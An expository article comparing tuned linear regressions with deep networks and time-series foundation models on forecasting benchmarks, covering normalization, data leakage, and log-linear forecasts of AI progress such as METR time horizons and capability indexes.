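FITS, the small frequency-based network, is also equivalent to ordinary regression when its input is roughly as long as its horizon or longer and it does not filter out high frequencies. NLinear adds the constraint that the weights in each row sum to 1, so if every past value rises by 10, every forecast also rises by 10.

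RLinear first applies instance normalization: it subtracts the mean of the input window from each value, divides by the window's standard deviation σ(x), and reverses both steps after forecasting. Toner and Darlow showed that its forecasts always have the form

forecast = Ax + bσ(x)

where each row of A again sums to 1. This is still a linear regression, with the window's standard deviation as one more input.

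All these models minimize squared error, so least squares can compute the best solution for each one directly. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights gradually and is used to train neural networks, only approaches that solution. After 50 rounds of training, the weights of four such models on ETTh1 were nearly identical to one another and to the exact solution. The exact solution had lower test error than gradient descent in 23 of 32 combinations of dataset and horizon, usually by a very small margin.

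Comparing a network with DLinear, NLinear, RLinear and FITS therefore tests it against little more than one regression, with and without normalization. Beating all four is much weaker evidence for the network than beating four independent methods would be.

These regressions are simple in form but have many parameters. With 720 past values and a horizon of 336 steps, the table W has 241,920 weights, compared with a handful of coefficients in HAR or a log-linear trend, so the model can easily overfit a small dataset.

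### Tuning the regression on GIFT-Eval

More recent comparisons use larger suites. *GIFT-Eval* (2024) evaluates 17 models on 23 test datasets from seven domains, at ten frequencies. It has become a standard leaderboard for time-series foundation models. The simple baselines compared with these models are typically the seasonal naive forecast and a lightly tuned DLinear.

The 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* carefully tuned an ordinary linear regression on this suite. The regression outperformed the Base version of Chronos, a foundation model from Amazon, and many deep-learning methods, including iTransformer. The paper argues that a suite on which linear regression does this well needs stronger baselines and more datasets with nonlinear patterns.

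On *WhatIf-Bench*, a suite for forecasts that depend on known interventions, tuning raised the default regressions' skill scores by 7 to 9 points. The default regressions predicted the outcome from only the other variables at each time step. They could not use the outcome's latest value, because that value is unknown for every future step after the first. The tuning changed how the training rows were built, which inputs the models used and how many past values they received. These variants were chosen by their test scores, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller.

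### Normalization does much of the work

Toner and Darlow report results for the same regression with and without normalization, which makes it possible to separate the effect of normalization from that of the model. The table shows squared errors for forecasts 720 steps ahead.

| Dataset | Least squares | Same weights trained by gradient descent | Least squares with instance normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
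| ETTh1 | 0.491 | 0.512 | 0.460 |
| ETTh2 | 0.900 | 0.619 | 0.380 |
| ETTm1 | 0.413 | 0.426 | 0.415 |
| ETTm2 | 0.415 | 0.362 | 0.349 |
| Electricity | 0.197 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Traffic | 0.450 | 0.451 | 0.448 |
| Weather | 0.304 | 0.310 | 0.307 |
| Exchange rates | 1.392 | 0.717 | 0.992 |

Normalization cut the error on ETTh2 by 58%, more than most published improvements in network design. It helps when the level of a series changes between the training and test periods, because the normalized regression forecasts departures from the recent average instead of the raw level. It made the forecasts of electricity use slightly worse.

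The middle column also shows that gradient descent beat the exact solution on ETTh2, ETTm2 and exchange rates, because training stopped before the weights had fully adapted to noise in the training data. Early stopping works much like the penalty in ridge regression. Toner and Darlow's least-squares models had no penalty, so a tuned ridge regression is the natural next step and a stronger benchmark than either method.

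Preprocessing also affects the accuracy of deep networks. *Beyond Holistic Models* (2026) combined the components of deep forecasting models in many ways and measured how much each stage contributed to the differences in accuracy. Preprocessing accounted for 66.6% of the explained variation, and normalization alone for 63.0%, while the network's architecture accounted for 8.0%. These shares depend on which options the study included, and a few very poor options at one stage would inflate that stage's share.

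*Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) tested 11 forecasting methods with each of 16 reversible preprocessing procedures and found that the choice of preprocessing could change which method ranked first. If a paper normalizes the data for only its new network or only its regression, the comparison mostly measures the effect of normalization.

### TimesFM-3 against classical methods

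Foundation models have improved since the version of Chronos that the tuned regression beat. On August 31, 2026, Google released TimesFM-3, which has 330 million parameters and was pretrained on more than a trillion data points. Its developers report that it ranks first among pretrained models on three public suites. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested it on artificial series that did not exist when Google trained it, so it could not have memorized them.

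They generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, including autoregressions, seasonal series, sudden breaks, growth that levels off and sales that are usually zero. Each series had 24, 48, 96 or 200 past values, and each method forecast the next twelve. The classical methods included AutoARIMA and AutoETS, which automatically select an ARIMA or exponential-smoothing model, and Theta, a simple method that won an earlier forecasting competition. None was a log-linear regression. The table shows each method's error divided by that of the best method for the same process and length.

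| Method | Median ratio | Worst ratio | Worst ratio without the shortest seasonal series |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| AutoETS | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3 was the most accurate method in 16 of the 36 combinations, and different classical methods were the most accurate in the other 20. The main strength of TimesFM-3 was that it never failed badly. That would be useful to a forecaster with thousands of varied series and no time to inspect them, since nobody knows in advance which classical method will be most accurate for each series.

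Ebrahim and his coauthors had expected classical methods to do best on data from the kind of process each method assumes, especially when the series were short. But on 24-month series from an exponential-smoothing process, AutoETS had a scaled error of 3.03, against 1.15 for TimesFM-3 and 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast. With only two yearly cycles of data, AutoETS never selected a seasonal model. A forecaster who knows that sales peak every December would avoid that mistake, as would a regression with an input for the value twelve months earlier.

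With four or more cycles, the order reversed. AutoARIMA's error was 21% to 24% below TimesFM-3's on data from a seasonal ARIMA process. The researchers gave the classical methods one advantage, the length of the cycle. But giving TimesFM-3 the month of the year as an extra input did not close the gap, and in most cases slightly widened it.

On series that were mostly zeros, TimesFM-3 had a much lower absolute error than the general classical methods, but forecasting zero for every month had an even lower error. Forecasting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the median of such a series is near zero, so a low score here does not demonstrate skill. When the researchers used the mean of TimesFM-3's forecast distribution and scored it by squared error, it was about as accurate as forecasting the average of past sales.

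TimesFM-3 was also less reliable at longer horizons. In a 48-step version of the test, TimesFM-3 and two other foundation models forecast a decline for series that had grown to a plateau of about 200 and stayed there. TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by the last step. Its scaled error on these series was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for AutoARIMA and 1.11 for the seasonal naive forecast. A log-linear trend fitted to the whole history would have made the opposite error, forecasting continued growth.

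### Where pretraining helps

The advantage on real data is clearest when the history is short. Ebrahim and colleagues took 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition and gave each method either the last 24, 48 or 96 months or the full history.

| Method | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex, a foundation model with 35 million parameters | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
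| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

*Mean absolute scaled error on the competition's official 18-month test period.*

With two years of data, TimesFM-3's error was 11% lower than AutoARIMA's. With four years, a plain average of three classical methods matched TimesFM-3. Pretraining seems to substitute for the history that a short series lacks. On the full histories, the four best entries from the 2018 competition ranked ahead of every foundation model in the study.

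Pretrained models also did well on *WhatIf-Bench*. Even when tuned on the test set, boosted decision trees only matched Chronos-2, a newer model in the Chronos family, and scored well below TimesFM-3 and several others. This is the strongest evidence here against the view that tuned simple models can always match pretrained ones. The tasks involve several related variables, so pretrained models can benefit more from patterns learned from other data.

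Linear models can also be pretrained. *Super-Linear* (2025) combines many linear forecasters, pretrained on a large collection of series, with a component that chooses among them. With 2.5 million parameters, it was competitive with much larger transformers on GIFT-Eval, and its scaled error was 16% lower than that of TTM, the small network that narrowly led Log-HAR on volatility. Some of foundation models' advantage may therefore come from pretraining on many series rather than from a nonlinear architecture.

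### Exponential growth and leading indicators

Average scores on a large suite can hide failures on very easy series. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three foundation models, Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, on 28 elementary patterns such as straight lines, waves and random noise. Each model had to forecast the next 48 values from the previous 208.

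Chronos-2 continued straight lines almost perfectly but underestimated exponential growth. The true series rose 1.9 times as much at each step as the forecast did, though the model's error was still only 37% of a persistence forecast's. A log-linear trend forecasts a pure exponential series exactly.

When the researchers trained Chronos-2 further on exponential series, its percentage error on them fell by more than half, so the failure is not built into the network. But further training on all 28 patterns together helped only slightly, and gains on some patterns came with losses on others. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect a limit in the architecture, but say longer training might help.

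They also tested whether models can use a leading indicator, a second series that moves before the one being forecast. Their real-world example was the Delaware River, where water passing one gauge reaches another about 14 hours later. Adding the upstream gauge cut DLinear's scaled error from 8.82 to 6.69, but Chronos-2's only from 7.16 to 6.74. The two models' errors were then almost equal, although DLinear had 840 parameters and trained in a few minutes on an ordinary processor. In a more artificial test, where the indicator was the future price of Nvidia's stock, DLinear's error fell by 62% and Chronos-2's by 6%.

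A regression suits the river example because one input, at one known delay, carries most of the information. An analyst who knows such a relationship can build it into a benchmark in a few minutes.

### Periodic data and leaked data

The test suites are open to criticism, for good reasons that do not all favor the same side. Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) object in *Seeking SOTA* that the nine datasets Zeng used are too regular. Electricity use, traffic and weather have strong daily, weekly or yearly cycles that continue from the training period into the test period. A model that copies the cycle only has to forecast a slowly changing trend on top of it, and a linear model can do both. One published model with fewer than 1,000 parameters has matched or beaten much larger networks on these data.

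If Saqur and colleagues are right, Zeng's result shows that the transformers added nothing on periodic series, but it is weaker evidence about series with breaks, changing volatility or shifting relationships. The simulations with TimesFM-3 are consistent with this. The classical methods did best on seasonal series with enough history, and TimesFM-3 did somewhat better after sudden breaks. The exchange-rate data are an exception among the nine datasets because they have no strong cycle, and the transformers lost to persistence on them as well. Saqur and colleagues want researchers to add less regular datasets and include classical baselines suited to each kind of series.

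As in volatility forecasting, leakage is a particular problem for pretrained models. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced the data behind 22 published foundation models. Only 6% of the 401 datasets they identified had never been used to train any model. The ETT datasets, which many papers treat as unseen, were in the pretraining data of at least one model. Copies are hard to spot because the same data circulate under different names, scales and frequencies.

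A model can learn about a test period from other series that cover the same dates, even if the test series is kept out of its training data. In an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz that Meyer and colleagues describe, a model forecast passenger numbers on the Madrid metro without any metro data in training. When its training data on buses, trains and roads stopped before the test period, its average error was 439. When that data continued through the test period, the error was 248, or 43% lower.

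Meyer and colleagues then tried a less extreme case. They trained a small transformer on 484 series, including seven stock indexes, and used it to forecast an eighth index, the S&P 500, during the market crash of early 2020. When the data for the seven indexes ran through 2020, the average error up to May 1 was about 190 points, compared with 217 when the data stopped in December 2019. The model with the later data did better in eight of ten training runs. After May 1 the two versions were equally accurate. No one yet knows how much this kind of leakage helps the large commercial models.

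They propose to fix this by testing only on dates after the latest training data of any model in the comparison. Ebrahim and colleagues came close to this by forecasting 101 monthly U.S. economic series from January 2025 to June 2026. TimesFM-3's documented training data end in 2023. AutoARIMA had the lowest average error, at 0.540, followed by TiRex at 0.556 and TimesFM-3 at 0.607, but the differences were not statistically significant. The sample is small, but it provides no evidence that the pretrained models forecast ordinary economic data better than AutoARIMA.

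Leakage can inflate a foundation model's score, which makes its wins less convincing and its losses more convincing. The tuned regression beat Chronos on GIFT-Eval despite any advantage Chronos may have had from overlapping data.

### Raw values, logarithms and growth rates

Almost none of these regressions is log-linear, so their success supports linear models on past values more than the use of logarithms. The logarithm can't be used on several of the datasets, because temperatures can be negative and an empty road has an occupancy of zero. The economic series would have been well suited to testing it, but Ebrahim and colleagues gave every method the raw levels.

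Instance normalization already provides one benefit of logarithms. If every value in the input window is 1,000 times larger, RLinear's forecast is also 1,000 times larger, so one set of weights can work for both a small shop and a national chain. A regression on logarithms has the same property when the weights on its past values sum to 1. Unlike logarithms, normalization needs no correction for retransformation, because the regression is fitted to squared error in the original units.

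The two approaches differ when series grow at different rates. Suppose one product's sales are 100, 110 and 121, and another's are 100, 120 and 144. The rule "next logarithm = 2 × latest logarithm − previous logarithm" continues both correctly, to 133.1 and 172.8. The same weights applied to raw values give 132 and 168, and the gap widens quickly with the horizon. Twenty steps ahead, a straight line through the last two values of the first series reaches 341, while 10% growth reaches 814.

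A regression on the raw values can do better by learning the growth rates from data. With weights of 2.3 and −1.32 on the last two values, it forecasts both products exactly. If a product growing at a third rate were added, the regression on logarithms would need no change, but the raw regression would need a third past value and new weights, which are hard to estimate from noisy data.

For a general suite, the sensible minimum is therefore a ridge regression with enough past values to cover the longest important cycle. One version is fitted to normalized raw values and, where all the data are positive, another is fitted to logarithms. The researcher can choose between them for each dataset using data from before the test period. DLinear with default settings is not a substitute for the logarithmic version, because a network's advantage over DLinear on steadily growing series may be no more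 than the gain from taking logarithms.

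## Forecasting AI progress with a straight line on a log scale

Many forecasts of AI progress use log-linear trends, because some measures of AI ability have grown at a roughly constant percentage rate for years. The best known of these measures is the time horizon, developed by the research nonprofit METR. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the time horizon of the best AIs had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

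### Two separate regressions

METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of their successful attempts as each task's length. The 170 tasks in the 2025 study took people between one second and 30 hours, and each AI attempted each task about eight times. METR then fitted a logistic regression for each AI, relating its chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

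log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. An AI with a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope β of 0.6 would complete 80% of tasks that take about 12 minutes, 65% of 30-minute tasks, and 35% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would therefore be about a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues similarly found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

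Release dates enter only in a separate log-linear regression, which has one data point for each AI:

log h = a + b × release date + ε

In the regression that forecasts progress, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, so the slope b is log(2)/207, or 0.00335 a day, and horizons grow 3.4-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days corresponds to growth of 4.6-fold to 2.9-fold a year.

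OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 91 times longer, or 6.5 doublings. Those doublings would take 3.7 years at 207 days each, so an AI would reach a one-month horizon at the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031.

Claude Opus 4.5, released 222 days after o3, provides a small check. METR put its horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with a coauthor of the study. Growth from o3's horizon at the estimated rate gives 3 hours and 51 minutes, which is 20% too low, while persistence gives 1 hour and 50 minutes, which is 62% too low. The fitted line would have done worse than growth from o3's horizon, because o3 was already significantly above the line.

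### Better curves for task length

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked for a better version of METR's logistic regression, using METR's results for 26 AIs on a newer set of 228 tasks. They began by choosing a strong baseline. METR's original method estimates a separate slope β for each AI, which requires 52 coefficients. A version METR had also tried uses one slope for all the AIs and requires only 27.

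They fitted each version on some families of related tasks and scored its predictions on the others. They combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks to get 12 measures. The version with one slope beat the original on 11 of them, so they adopted it as the baseline. They call it log-linear because the log-odds of success are a linear function of log task length, although the outcome itself is binary rather than logged.

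One of their alternatives replaces the straight line in log task length with a spline, a smooth curve that can flatten or steepen but never turn down. The other is an item-response model, a type that psychologists developed for exams. It estimates a difficulty for each task and an ability for each AI, and it allows for similarities within task families and between repeated runs. Repeated runs are much less informative than the baseline assumes. If they were independent, all of an AI's runs on a task would have the same result about 60% of the time, but they did 83% of the time.

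Both alternatives scored better on average than the baseline on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from GPT-4-era AIs, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the three fitted curves were nearly identical, and for most individual AIs the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The baseline fits the GPT-4 era badly because tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AIs. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on a log scale. If ability improved steadily, the true time horizon would jump as AIs passed through this range, and a forecaster might mistake the jump for faster progress.

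METR's published horizons mostly avoid that leap, apparently by accident. After rescaling, the abilities from the item-response model matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). The item-response model's own horizons matched them less closely. The simple regression may therefore have measured general ability on these tasks more accurately than task length.

None of these results tests the growth trend. Nguyen and Fithian held out tasks rather than later AIs, did not use release dates in any of their models, and state that they do not challenge the exponential growth. Even with a better curve for task length, the log-linear regression on release dates could still be the best forecast of next year's horizon.

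### Backtests on benchmark scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did test forecasts of later models. They used 38 language models and six benchmarks, and repeatedly fitted six methods to earlier models and forecast the scores of later ones. A score cannot exceed 100%, so a log-linear trend would eventually overshoot. Their simplest method puts the straight line on the log-odds instead:

log(score/(1 − score)) = a + b × release date

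At low scores the log-odds are close to the logarithm of the score, so the forecast grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off.

Other methods first fit a straight line from release date to a general measure of ability, then fit an S-shaped curve from that measure to the benchmark score. One such measure is a model's Elo rating, which is calculated from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. Another is the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Pimpale and colleagues also tried each method with the logarithm of training compute instead of the release date.

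| Intermediate step | From release date | From log training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Elo rating | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| First principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

*Root mean square error on the best models of their time, where scores run from 0 to 1.*

The best method's error was 34% lower than that of the direct forecast from release date. It still assumes that ability rises in a straight line over time, so its advantage came from using results on other benchmarks, not from a more complex growth curve. The intermediate step also made one forecast, from compute through Elo, much worse. Pimpale and colleagues warn that the errors are noisy because each test period had few top models. They did not include persistence in the comparison.

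How a benchmark is run can affect a forecast more than the choice of forecasting method. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with simple tools and 62% with the best publicly known setup. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best setup. The 33-point gap is far larger than any difference between methods in their backtests.

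In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) also tested a foundation model as a forecaster, but on a different question: how a fixed language model's score changes as the test material gets newer. They scored 19 open models on 12 datasets and predicted each model's result on the next year's or month's material. They repeated the monthly test with published results from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems.

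| Forecast | Yearly | Monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 0.0308 | 0.0216 | 0.1549 |
| Linear trend | 0.0276 | 0.0153 | 0.0854 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.0209 | 0.0137 | 0.0907 |
| Persistence | 0.0200 | 0.0174 | 0.0851 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.0194 | 0.0134 | 0.0884 |

*Mean absolute error, where scores run from 0 to 1.*

On the yearly data, Chronos-2 had a skill score of 37% against the historical mean but only 3% against persistence. On the monthly data, it beat persistence by 23% and exponential smoothing by 3%, but it lost to persistence on LiveCodeBench. The yearly linear trend did much worse than persistence, which suggests that a straight line is a poor minimum benchmark when scores drift without a steady direction. The study provides little evidence about progress from one AI to the next, because the models it tested did not change.

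### When growth changes pace

A log-linear trend is most likely to fail when growth speeds up or slows down. This has happened on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the index's method, which estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. Estimated capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85), so a straight line on this scale is comparable to exponential growth in the horizon.

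A line fitted to data available at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's scores. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then the top score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether other curves would have forecast better than a single straight line. It compared eight curves on four measures of AI progress, using only the data available at each forecast date. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best forecasts on three measures, including the logarithm of METR's time horizon. A single line did best on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

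The two-line forecast benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI chose to divide the models this way after reasoning models had already changed the trend. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 had no reasoning models to fit a line to. Several steadily accelerating curves also did well on the three measures, so the study could not establish a precise growth rate. These curves can diverge widely over three years even if they agree closely over six months.

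Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro 154 points in November 2025, so growth of 14 points a year would lead to a score of about 168 in November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, about five months ahead of that path. One high score could reflect a steeper trend, an early release or a one-time jump.

The clearest departure from a single straight line is in pretraining loss, which measures how well a language model predicts unseen text before later stages of training. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of it in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) covers 13 OpenAI models tested on the same sample of the company's code. It fits two straight lines that meet at a break to the logarithm of perplexity, which is lower when predictions are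 better. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

After that break, the old trend would have predicted only 14% of the improvement, so its error would have been 86% as large as that of persistence. A forecaster in January could not have predicted the break from the regression alone.

However, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the break in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research and extra computing power at once. gw calls this the "null hypothesis to beat". If the faster rate lasted from February to November 2026, the average since late 2022 would be about 0.047 a year, twice the old rate but less than a third of the new one. This average would be a better guide to the future if 2026 was a year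 of catching up.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it omits reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). At 14 points a year, the 22-point gap equals about 19 months of progress.

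The measures can also disagree in the other direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR is investigating why loss has broken its trend while Epoch AI's index and another capability index have not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. A break in loss is therefore weak evidence that the time horizon or the capability index will accelerate too.

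### Why a better curve is hard to prove

Small samples make it hard to show that any other forecasting method is better than a straight line. Suppose the doubling time of the time horizon falls from seven months to four, and each new AI's measured horizon typically differs from the trend by a factor of 1.4, or about half a doubling. The two trends separate by 1/4 − 1/7, or 0.107 doublings a month, so they take about nine months to differ by one doubling, which is twice the typical deviation. Measuring several new AIs would make the change detectable sooner, but only a few releases a year set a new record.

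Those releases are not independent evidence either. Successive models from one company share data and methods, and different companies can have the best model at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, argues that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, but a line through the best model at each date can look as if progress accelerated twice. A forecaster who expects repeated acceleration would extend the same data very differently from one who expects each company to speed up once.

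A jump is also hard to distinguish from a steeper slope. Suppose an index that had been rising by 14 points a year jumps by 7 points and then resumes its old pace. Six months later, it is 14 points higher than just before the jump, the same as if its growth rate had doubled. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's plot of capability scores for Anthropic's models with different selections of models. METR had argued against a jump alone, but dprkay found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data well.

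Changes to the tasks create another problem. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AIs, so an unusually easy set raises every AI's estimated horizon. This shared error has little effect on the slope as long as the tasks stay the same, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. But if METR adds easier or harder tasks partway through, the error changes on that date and can look like a change in progress. Testing the older AIs on the new tasks would remove the problem, but some are no longer available, and Kwa and colleagues already had to use a substitute for the original GPT-3.

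The tasks are also too short to test the forecast of a one-month horizon, since the longest take people about 30 hours. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. Longer tasks might include another range in which length has little to do with difficulty, and a straight line fitted to today's tasks would not show it.

### What a forecast of acceleration has to show in advance

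A forecaster who expects growth to speed up cannot yet show lower errors, but can show how often the same method would have raised false alarms. Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. Under moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none.

The false-alarm rate matters because real accelerations are probably uncommon. Suppose one period in five contains an acceleration, and the method detects 90% of them. Out of 100 periods, it would raise 18 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so fewer than two in five alarms would be real. On actual data, the method estimated that growth became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just below the threshold of 2. The first reasoning models came out several months later, so either something else caused the change or the estimated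 date is imprecise.

The forecaster also has to specify how much faster growth will be, when the change will start, and whether it will be a one-time jump or a lasting increase in slope. Starting from 174 points in November 2026, growth of 14 points a year gives 181 in May 2027 and 188 in November, while growth of 28 points a year gives 188 and 202. The two forecasts differ by 7 points in May, which is the width of Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone. A score of 188 in May would therefore favor the faster forecast but not confirm it. The November comparison would be much more informative because the forecasts differ by 14 points.

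The benchmarks should include both a long-run line and a line refitted to recent AI models. The long-run line has been easy to beat since 2024, and a complex forecasting model that beats only that line may just be giving recent data more weight. The forecaster should also fix the tasks, the tools each AI can use and the rule for choosing which AI models count, since each of these can change the result by more than the predicted acceleration.

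Finally, a proposed cause should imply a prediction that can be checked separately. If the cause is a backlog of pretraining improvements, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used them up. If AI is speeding up AI research, the faster pace should continue, and companies that rely more on AI for their research should improve faster. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that the field has few forecasts whose outcomes are already known. Recording predictions like these before the next models appear would add to that number.

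## When added complexity is worth it, and who has to prove it

Tests often fail to settle whether a complex model forecasts better than a regression, but a forecaster still has to choose one. Many forecasters put the burden of proof on those who favor the complex model. They argue that complex models can fit noise, that the people who build them have more settings to try and more to gain from reporting a win, and that the models take more work to run, check and explain. If the two are equally accurate, a forecaster should therefore use the regression.

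Researchers and businesses need this rule for different purposes. A researcher who claims that a new network forecasts better must support that claim, even if the network is cheap. A business choosing a model makes no such claim and only wants the lowest total cost, so these considerations matter to it only if they affect errors or expenses.

### Fitting noise

Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, collected 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers. The simple method was more accurate, or about as accurate, in 81 of them. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods' errors were 27% larger on average.

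They call their own assessments crude, and there are reasons to think the 27% overstates the case. Some comparisons set simple methods against the average of many complex ones, so a few terrible entrants that no forecaster would choose could create a large gap. Counting similar results in favor of the simple method also assumes that ties should go to it, which the evidence is partly meant to support. And the review defines a simple method as one its users can understand, so it covers much more than machine learning, including a comparison of role-playing exercises with game theorists' predictions.

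Sometimes the complex model was itself a regression. In a study of television audiences for sporting events, a regression with one input had errors 37% lower than those of two regressions with more inputs, and 22% lower than the average of three neural networks. With only 34 past events to learn from, the regressions with more inputs did worse than the networks.

More recent evidence shows that a model can fit a lot of noise and still predict well. Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, predicted the logarithm of house values from 150 characteristics of each home. They fitted their models to 10,000 homes and tested them on 41,808 others. A random forest's R² fell from 85.1% on the first group to 45.5% on the second, while a linear regression's fell only from 47.3% to 41.7%. The forest overfitted far more but still predicted better on new homes. The risk of fitting noise is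 therefore a reason to require out-of-sample tests, but little reason to reject a model that has passed a good one.

### Settings and incentives

Flexible models usually depend more on their settings than simple ones do. In the house-price study, a single decision tree's R² rose from 34.4% with the software's default settings to 39.9% after tuning. In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) used 7,289 hours of computing time to tune four types of deep network. Tuning is legitimate if it uses only data from before the test period, but a researcher who checks the test scores while tuning gets another chance at a lucky result with every extra setting.

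Researchers also have reasons to prefer complexity. Green and Armstrong describe an experiment in which 200 people with postgraduate degrees judged two research abstracts and rated an abstract higher when it included an irrelevant sentence with an equation. This is evidence about what impresses readers, not about whether any particular forecast is wrong. Advocates of simple methods have reputations to protect too, and Armstrong had been making this case since the 1970s. Green and Armstrong did, however, ask repeatedly for contrary evidence and publish their ratings so others could check them.

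A compulsory benchmark may only redirect these incentives. If journals accept any network that beats a particular regression, researchers can search for datasets and horizons on which that regression does badly, and nobody has much reason to improve it. LEAR, the shared benchmark for electricity prices, stopped being the best linear model within six years. Journals could reduce this problem by asking for the strongest simple method known at the time and by publishing improvements to it. A researcher whose model is much better would lose little under this stricter test. On the recordings from mouse brains, even a retuned linear model still did far worse than the networks.

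### Running, checking and explaining a model

Added complexity can require far more computing. Makridakis and colleagues needed 20,680 minutes, or about two weeks, to train 200 deep networks and forecast 1,045 monthly series, while a combination of two statistical methods took 78 minutes. Tuning took another 7,289 hours.

Complex models can also be hard to explain. Armstrong interviewed several analysts at a large firm that had paid a high price for a model of how advertising affected its market share. The vendor had given courses on it, but none of the analysts could explain how it worked. Regression results can be hard to interpret too. Green and Armstrong cite a survey that asked 90 economists at leading universities to interpret standard regression results, and about two thirds of their answers were substantively wrong.

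Simple methods can also take longer to run. *Enhancing Demand Forecasting in Retail* (Hewage, Perera and Bandara, 2025) forecast about 3,400 weekly sales series. LightGBM, which builds boosted decision trees, took 1.2 minutes. The simpler benchmark took 516 minutes, plus time for cleaning the data, probably because it required a separate exponential-smoothing model for each series. A log-linear regression would have been much faster, as the daily refits of HAR showed.

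The analyst's time usually costs more than the computing. If someone needs two days at $500 a day to choose a regression's inputs and check its errors, the regression costs $1,000 before it makes a forecast. A pretrained model needs no fitting, and running it on a few thousand short series may cost much less than that. In that case, if the two forecast equally well, the pretrained model should be preferred, because cost rather than simplicity should decide a tie.

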